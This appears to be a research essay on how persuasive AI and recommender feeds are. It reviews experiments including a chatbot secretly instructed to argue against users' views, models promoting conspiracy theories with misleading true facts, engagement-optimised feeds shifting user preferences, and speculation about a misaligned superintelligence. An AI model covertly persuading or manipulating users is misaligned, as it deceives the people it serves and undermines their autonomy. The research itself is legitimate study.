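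In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five difficult questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, and only people who were already very confident in their answers were more likely to follow the adviser that was right. People could therefore judge an adviser quite well by its results, but judging its arguments did not protect them from wrong advice.

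This is a problem for applying the theory of open vigilance to AI, because people rarely get such prompt feedback on politics, morals or how to bring up children. It is also consistent with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

Lying doesn't seem to help much when a model already has plenty to say. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling one model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Falsehoods may become more common in persuasive conversations simply because a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Lying does seem to help when the conclusion itself is false. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its power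 to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. In about one in seven of the conversations under that instruction, it did not promote the theory at all, and often argued against the theory instead.

The remaining 4.6 points came from true facts that the model selected and arranged to give a false impression. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at this, and fact-checkers would find no false sentence to correct. Companies can reduce the danger by training models to refuse. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theories in about a fifth of conversations, compared with 88% to 97% for the three other models in the same experiment. But this safeguard depends on a company choosing to build it, and it would not restrain a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

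### What carries over to a superintelligence

Whether AI is already a superhuman persuader depends on whether its writing speed counts. When both sides were free to write at full speed, AI beat every group of people that the researchers matched against it. When both had to write at human speed, it only drew with coached debaters. The comparison without a speed limit is the better guide to what AI can do in practice, since nobody running a campaign would slow it down. Matching the speeds is a better test of whether AI has any skill that people lack, and it has not yet shown one under those conditions.

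Debaters are also probably not the most persuasive people alive. Linch's scale of persuasive ability has a level for peak human performance, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person or Henry Kissinger negotiating, and a higher level for "genuinely superhuman persuasion". No experiment has compared AI with people like Clinton or Kissinger, who couldn't use many of their skills in a typed chat with a stranger.

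The human persuaders in these conversations hardly differed in how well they persuaded, whereas the argument from headroom assumes that people differ widely. Within each group, the standard deviation between individuals was only about 0.7 points, and there was no detectable variation among the elite debaters. A sceptic can take this to mean that skill adds little once a persuader knows the facts. A believer in superhuman persuasion can reply that typing held everyone back to a similar degree, and that no human persuader reached AI's average. I think the sceptic's case is stronger for typed conversations, because restricting the AI brought it down to the human persuaders' level.

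 A spoken contest, in which people's words would come several times faster, would show whether the same is true elsewhere.

By simple extrapolation, more claims, larger models and better training might together raise the immediate effect from about 14 points to somewhere above 20. If the effect then faded as fast as it does now, about three points would remain by the following year. That could decide a close election, but it would not transform how a society lives.

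Such forecasts assume that a superintelligence would persuade by the same methods as current models, only more effectively. A change of method has already made one such forecast too low. In 2024, results for single messages suggested that AI was close to a ceiling on persuasiveness. A year later, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* showed that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. The earlier result was correct about single messages, but it could not be used to predict the effect of conversation. A superintelligence might find other methods that nobody has tried, and trends among existing models cannot show whether such methods exist.

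Long relationships are the most obvious way AI might gain more influence than experiments have shown. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and that a record of good advice, built up over only four conversations, helped AI advisers more than human ones. An assistant that had been right about someone's health, work and money for ten years might have far more influence than any stranger in an experiment. But its user might instead have learned exactly when to ignore it.

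Researchers could learn more about persuasive skill by repeating the restricted contest with each new generation of models. A model that beat the best debaters with 55-word replies, sent a minute and a half apart, could not have won by writing more. Growing margins of victory from one generation to the next would make a much stronger case for persuasive skill far beyond the human range. If the models kept tying with the debaters, it would suggest that people are already close to the limit of what a few well-chosen sentences can do.

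## Whether persuasion works when nobody is paid to listen

In the experiments where AI out-persuaded experts, participants had agreed, usually for money, to discuss a subject the researchers chose. Sceptics expect AI to do much worse when it has to get people's attention first. Believers reply that AI assistants already have people's attention. The best test of this reply is the eight-week field experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla completed in autumn 2026.

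### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive assistant

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, including web search, voice and a daily news digest. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. To get those who enrolled used to the chatbot, the researchers paid them for four weeks to do tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

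The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups, which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In the covert group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's own view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. A control group used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third group also used it without the instructions, but at the end each member had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

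Basic income should have been an easy subject, because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to jobs, money and automation, which people often discuss. But the instructions let the chatbot raise the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
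|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The researchers also asked about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the covert effect was building up.

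### Few openings, and brief arguments

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. They then put an economic story at the top of everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the chatbot's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks. The average participant in the covert group had about 65 conversations, and basic income came up in roughly two.

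There would have been even fewer openings for persuasion on most political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

But lack of exposure explains only a small part of the tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion. If the 40% who never met the subject did not move at all, the effect on the others was

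0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla give a slightly higher estimate of 0.068. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and being in the covert group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points. Even on this estimate, people who heard the argument moved less than a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. So people who never heard the argument account for a factor of about two in the gap, and the argument's weaker effect on those who did accounts for a factor of about five.

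The arguments were probably weak because they were short. The sentences that named the policy totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the evidence that AI persuades largely by supplying a lot of information. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views didn't shift any more.

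The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas people in the covert group might have heard an argument weeks earlier. Among those who had had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent conversation.

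Nobody knows how long the open conversation's effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would have fallen to about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

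An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media. This difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared by the end of the main experiment. Participants became less convinced that social media harms young people, but their support for banning under-16s from it hardly changed.

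The researchers use the pilot to argue that their chatbot could persuade people once a subject came up. But the pilot's instructions were much more forceful than the ones on basic income. The researchers told the chatbot to use the strongest evidence for its side and not to volunteer any harms, and they did not limit it to one brief mention. The pilot is therefore better evidence that covert persuasion can work when the AI argues at length than that more brief mentions would work.

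### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI on a large scale in the 2026 midterm elections. By early September, researchers had identified at least 164 political ads that campaigns had made or altered with AI, at a cost of at least $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the total at $137 million by mid-October. Tadepalli's figure of at least $187 million comes from a later release by the same project. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 elections. The ratio is so large mainly because campaigns had spent only about $60,000 in 2024.

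About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, and Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli, citing The Washington Post, adds that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the ads had won over many voters late in the campaign, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic AI fabrications of a person), won the Texas Senate race. Republican strategists say campaigns are still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

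These results make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. Nobody assigned the ads at random, and a party can lose for many other reasons. If the ads gained Republicans one point, a four-point polling error would hide it. An AI-generated video may cost less to make than other ads, but like them it can't answer a viewer's objections. The ads' failure is therefore weak evidence about how well AI persuades people in conversation, where it has its clearest advantage.

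Chatbots that text voters are a better test. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used the chatbots (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). They can hold thousands of conversations in a day. A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

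Few voters reply to campaign texts. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7% replied to one campaign. A group supporting Chris Taylor in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded. That is about 0.9%, even though the group had selected voters it considered undecided. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, told NPR that 5–10% reply. But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the firm texted the same people several times.

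Cheaper messages may make this worse. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five political texts a day and found them extremely annoying. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes it worthwhile for every campaign to send more texts, people will probably ignore more of them. Rival AIs could therefore make each other's messages less effective without arguing against each other.

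### From a million texts to a few hundred votes

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a texting campaign could achieve. Tadepalli reports that 10–20% of the voters who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. The partner at Vector Political gave the same percentages for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which might take only a few minutes. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and that each long exchange works as well as the open conversation about basic income:

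1,000,000 × 1.7% = 17,000 replies

17,000 × 10–20% = 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges

1,700 to 3,400 × 21% ≈ 360 to 710 changed votes

The calculation assumes that each voter gets one text, that short exchanges persuade nobody, and that the effect lasts until election day. It also assumes that people change their vote for a candidate as easily as their opinion of basic income, and that everyone who changes their mind then votes. Most of these assumptions favour the campaign. Party loyalty makes votes harder to change, and some of the people who reply will already support the candidate. Assuming that short exchanges persuade nobody, however, lowers the estimate. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

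| Assumption changed | Votes changed per million texts |
|---|---|
| None | 360–710 |
| Every reply counts as a long exchange | 3,570 |
| Only 40% of the effect lasts until election day | 140–290 |
| The effect is 0.58 points, Kalla and Broockman's estimate for personal contact in general elections | 10–20 |
| Every long exchange changes a vote | 1,700–3,400 |

Perfect persuasion would multiply the original result by less than five, while getting ten times as many people to reply would multiply it by ten. In the hypothetical country of ten million adults, texting everybody would change between 3,600 and 7,100 votes. The winner of its election led by 80,000 votes, so reversing the outcome would require just over 40,000 people to switch sides.

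A company that already runs a popular assistant could persuade far more people than a texting campaign. Covert persuasion by a chatbot moved an average of about one in a hundred users, counting those who never heard the argument. At that rate, it would move 10,000 people among a million users, at least 14 times as many as a million texts would win over. If half the adults in the invented country used the same assistant, it would move 50,000 people, enough to change the result if they would all otherwise have voted for the winner.

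This second estimate is fragile because the one-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers paid people to use the chatbot regularly and added features that created openings for persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, though they accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Still, the comparison suggests that a persuader would gain more from controlling an assistant people already use than from improving the arguments in unsolicited messages.

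### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies willing to deceive people don't seem to have done much better than election campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report had gained a real following or scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

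Tadepalli also mentions a Midas Project investigation that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is his impression rather than a measurement.

The record is probably biased towards failures. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those whose accounts pass for ordinary people are harder to catch than those whose accounts talk only to each other. The five ratings also date from before AI had beaten expert persuaders, and fake accounts that post slogans don't use AI's strength in long conversations. But the operators had no audience, and a more persuasive model would not have solved that problem unless it could also attract one.

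### What a freer or more capable system could do

A company that cared less about secrecy could tell its assistant to argue more often and at greater length, but users might then leave. Even with the restrained instructions, the covert group rated the chatbot as trying harder to persuade them than the control group did, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and was 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. The covert group didn't use it measurably less during the experiment, but they had a financial reason to continue.

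The researchers also had the openly persuasive chatbot reply to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations. A separate model, trained to predict which replies users prefer, scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases. Users would therefore probably like an openly persuasive assistant less than a covert one, which gives a company that wants to keep its users some reason not to build one that argues openly.

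But people who notice an attempt to persuade them may still change their minds. Participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than an unrelated one, yet it still shifted their views. Noticing therefore protects people mainly when they can switch to another assistant or get the company to stop. Outsiders could help by regularly asking an assistant the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political. This would be harder if the assistant tailored its answers to each user based on years of conversation.

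The experiment also didn't use the most persuasive AI possible. Most conversations were probably with DeepSeek V3.2, the default model, since only 28% of participants ever chose the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. A superintelligence might be more persuasive in 54 words than either model, and might find natural openings that they missed.

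Intelligence would help less when people are not interested in the subject. In the last week of September 2026, only 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

The few people who do ask a chatbot for advice are unusually ready to listen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was undecided in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Campaigns are becoming interested in such answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that urged them to explain their candidates' positions more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and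 often cite YouTube interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can reach voters without texting them, but it doesn't control what the chatbot tells them.

Companions and personal agents might have much more influence than a chatbot that people have used for three months. An agent that sorts a person's email and news, for example, affects what they pay attention to. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AIs could also influence a person's allies and social media, so the person could not avoid AI influence just by refusing to use AI. No field experiment has tested this, but the lack of opportunities to persuade someone might matter less if the persuasion came from several sources at once.

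Finding openings for persuasion may also be less of a problem for changing a culture than for winning an election. People who never mention immigration to an assistant may still ask it how to discipline a child, what to cook or whether to forgive a friend, and it can favour one set of values just by answering. The pilot on social media is the closest the researchers came to testing this, but they had paid people to raise the subject, and the effect faded within about two months.

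Tadepalli is right that if present systems could easily change millions of minds, there should be some sign of it by now. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. Even with random assignment and 2,566 people in their final comparison, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla could not distinguish a one-point change in support from no change. An election has no control group, so a covert campaign with an effect of that size could go unnoticed. Tadepalli also deliberately leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Such an AI would not have to wait for people to raise a subject, because it would be choosing what they see.

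## What control of a recommendation feed does to opinion and behaviour

Whoever controls a feed can influence users by choosing which of other people's posts they see, without making any arguments of their own. Researchers have run field experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) to measure how much this changes opinions. Most found a small effect or none, but in one, X's own algorithm shifted several political opinions by about 5 to 7 percentage points in seven weeks.

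### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms rank posts largely by how much engagement they expect them to get, in the form of clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a simple version of such a system. It shows each user a list of N news items. The chance that she clicks on an item depends on its place in the list and on how well its political slant suits her:

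chance of a click ∝ β^(N − rank) × C

Here β measures how much moving up one place in the list increases an item's clicks, and C is how often people with her views choose items with that slant. If β were 1.2, the top item in a list of ten would get about five times as many clicks as the bottom one, other things being equal.

Each click adds one point to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds η more. Popular items move up the list for the next user. If η is 100, an item that five people click on and share gets 505 points, while an item that 95 people only click on gets 95. A minority who like and share a lot can therefore decide what the majority sees, and people with extreme views tend to like and share the most. The system can also personalise the list, so that clicks by left-wing users count for less in other users' lists. This hides the other side's favourites from moderates but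 still shows them what the extreme members of their own side have promoted.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested two news rankings on human participants, one that personalised the news and gave a large reward for active engagement, and one that did neither. People clicked on more extreme and more polarised news with the first ranking. The experiment did not measure whether their beliefs changed.

People also engage with posts they disapprove of. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on research suggesting that X favours such posts because people reply to them to disagree. Software that counts angry replies as successes will show people more of the posts that provoke them.

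### Why a feed might gain by changing its users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that the best way for an algorithm to get clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what people like. zdgroff (2021), who quoted the passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this a bold claim and asked for evidence.

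Russell and others later set out the reasoning formally. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, treat recommendation as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects the situation in which the system makes the next one. At step t, the system shows the user a list of items and she picks one, x_t. Her preferences at that moment, u_t, give a value to every possible item, and her engagement is

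r_t = u_t · x_t

What she has seen then affects her preferences at the next step. A myopic system picks whatever maximises r_t now. A long-run system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing each list from everything that has happened so far, that maximises the expected total:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

Suppose a feed shows someone one video a day for two days, and each video is about either gardening or a political quarrel. At first she would watch five minutes of gardening or three minutes of the quarrel. Gardening videos don't change her preferences. But if she sees the quarrel on the first day, she wants to know what happened next and would watch nine minutes of it on the second.

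| Shown on day 1 and day 2 | Minutes watched | Minutes by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Gardening, quarrel | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 |
| Quarrel, gardening | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| Quarrel, quarrel | 3 + 9 = 12 | 6 |

The myopic system shows her gardening twice, while the long-run system shows her the quarrel twice, because that loses two minutes on the first day but gains four on the second. The long-run system can do this without any concept of a preference, using only data in which people who watched quarrels came back for more. Judged by her original preferences, this is the worst of the four outcomes.

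Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained recommenders on simulated users. They compared a myopic system, a system trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the policy with the highest total reward, and a third system trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. They judged the shifts by scoring each system's recommendations against users' original preferences and against the preferences users would have developed from seeing random items.

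| System | Engagement | Score by original preferences | Score by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by driving users' preferences into one narrow region. The myopic system pushed them the same way but less strongly, so making a system myopic is only a partial safeguard. The penalty worked, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-run system. It would also discourage changes that users might welcome, such as acquiring a taste for something difficult.

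These results show that the incentive can exist, but they don't show that real feeds act on it. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which manipulating preferences would be rewarded, and their simulated users adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected to see. But real platforms do now reward more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that credits recommendations when users later stay longer or take up interests beyond their established ones. It improved engagement and retention in randomised tests, and Pinterest has deployed it. Users may have been open to some of those new interests all along, and we can't tell from the engagement figures which ones the feed created.

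A feed can also make a brief influence last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender adapted to how people behaved during the campaign, and they kept using the platform more after the campaign ended, an unintended effect.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

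The largest tests of real feeds took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month test that gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Yet the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

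Another experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This reduced the political news they saw but had no significant effect on polarisation, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether hearing mainly from their own side makes people more extreme. For three months they showed some of their 23,377 participants less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, cutting its share of what those participants saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The participants who were shown less like-minded content were more likely than the control group to engage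 with the like-minded posts they did see.

Part of the explanation may be that only 6.9% of what the median American user sees on Facebook is political. Participants with altered feeds saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. If 6.9% of the missing posts were political, the experiment removed three or four like-minded political posts a day from each participant's feed, and participants could still encounter political views through television, friends and other websites.

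Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the normal feed that the experiments used for comparison was unusual for part of the period. More importantly, the participants had already been using these platforms, often for years. If a feed had formed some of their opinions in that time, three months of a different feed might not undo the effect. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't measure earlier or cumulative effects, and that seeing more like-minded content might polarise people more than seeing less of it depolarises them.

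### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

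| Outcome | Effect of switching on, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
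| Following any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is distinguishable from zero. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.017 in the same direction, and that estimate is precise enough to make a liberal shift of 0.12 very unlikely. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other one. Opinion seems to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

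The change in what people saw was fairly modest. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts 1.0 point, and posts from political activists 5.9 points. The largest difference was in posts from news organisations, which were 15.5 points less common. The experiment can't show how much of the shift in opinion came from seeing more posts from activists and how much from seeing less news.

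Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people began to follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists. A chronological feed contains everything from the accounts a user follows, so these users would keep seeing the activists' posts after switching the algorithm off. In a small subsample, people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts on their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. This would also explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect, because those experiments removed an algorithm that had already influenced whom people followed.

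The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points, from 8.0% to 11.7%, while opinions shifted by 5 to 7 points, so the algorithm probably also influenced people who followed nobody new. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed kept the same views and followed accounts when they left it. The researchers inferred from this that the effect lasts, but they never moved the same people onto the feed and then off it.

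The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on also comes from only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed over the default algorithmic one. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways that no survey recorded. They might react more strongly to it because it is new to them, or less strongly because they distrust it. The confidence intervals are also wide, and most come close to zero.

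Gauthier and colleagues observed a shift in this direction on only one platform at one time. They note that the direction may depend on the owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had bought the company the year before. But earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts under the previous owners.

### Feeds built to reduce hostility

Two other experiments changed the algorithm's choices instead of switching it off. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed, and a language model scored every political post for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. The researchers counted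 a post as polarising if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

People used their feeds normally for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed polarising posts down some people's feeds and added more to others'. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). A 23% increase in polarising posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suggestion that adding such content may have a larger effect than removing it, though both estimates are too uncertain to prove it. People also felt angrier and sadder while reading the more hostile feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

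Almost three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Participants also didn't use X significantly more or less. People can recognise an openly persuasive chatbot as biased, but they can't easily tell which posts a feed has left out.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. Over six months around the same election, 9,386 people using desktop computers had either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added reliable news, posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

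Together, the five alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. This change is small, and it equals about two and a half years of the recent rise in American polarisation mainly because that rise has been slow, at roughly 0.6 degrees a year. The feeds had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, by less than half a minute a day in each case, and reported slightly worse experiences.

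Six months of treatment in Stray and colleagues' experiment had no larger effect than one week in Piccardi and colleagues'. The two experiments used different feeds and measures, so the comparison is loose. Stray and colleagues think users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. If so, their result is close to the full effect on an individual, and several more years of the same feed would add little.

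### What a more capable system could add

None of these feeds learned how to change opinions. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the commercial feeds were optimised for engagement, and any political effect was probably a by-product. The researchers designed their feeds to change how people felt, but those feeds sorted posts by fixed rules, without feedback on which posts had worked.

A platform could collect that information by placing short survey questions among the posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Their participants answered around 13 questions about the opposing party in ten days. A company with millions of users could use such answers, instead of engagement, as the reward in Carroll and colleagues' decision problem. The system would then learn which sequences of posts changed which people's answers, without anyone having to write an argument. Existing methods would be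 enough to attempt this, and a superintelligence should be much better at it.

It is hard to say how much better. The two most effective feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, about one and a half times the average for all five feeds, and the difference could be due to chance. A system that chose a different feed for each person might do far more than any of these feeds, but it would have only part of that person's attention. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, half the participants spent less than about 19 minutes a day on their X feeds, or 2% of their waking hours. Users can also leave. In Guess and colleagues' study, some users got bored with the chronological feed and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

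A recommender is also limited by the posts available to it. To show people more hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds. When people wrote all the posts, a recommender couldn't promote an opinion that nobody had expressed. A superintelligence that could both write and rank posts wouldn't have this limit, but no experiment has tested that combination.

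Even so, an ordinary feed has a large effect compared with covert persuasion by a chatbot. Switching on X's algorithm for seven weeks had more than three times the effect of the eight-week experiment in which a chatbot tried to change opinions on basic income. The questions and participants were different, but the amount of exposure may explain much of the gap. The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, X's algorithm would have shown each user more than 200 additional conservative posts in seven weeks.

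These experiments don't show that a feed can change every kind of belief. X's algorithm changed opinions about current events, on which people are still making up their minds, but not party loyalty. If two million adults in the invented country of ten million switched to such a feed, a shift of 5.5 points would change 110,000 people's opinion of a criminal investigation. That is more than the 80,000-vote margin in the country's election, but perhaps none of those people would vote differently. None of the experiments measured norms about family, religion or honesty, which may be as stable as party loyalty or as changeable as opinions of Zelensky.

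Randomised trials of individuals also miss effects that spread from one person to another. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with chronological feeds still saw posts by friends whose feeds were algorithmic, so any anger the algorithm had stirred up in those friends would have reached both groups.

The people who write posts also respond to the algorithm. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A politician who gets ten times the audience for an insult will probably write more insults, and people who have never used the platform may hear them on television. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand volunteers won't affect what the politician writes, because they are too small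 a part of her audience, but she would notice within days if the platform changed the feed for everyone.

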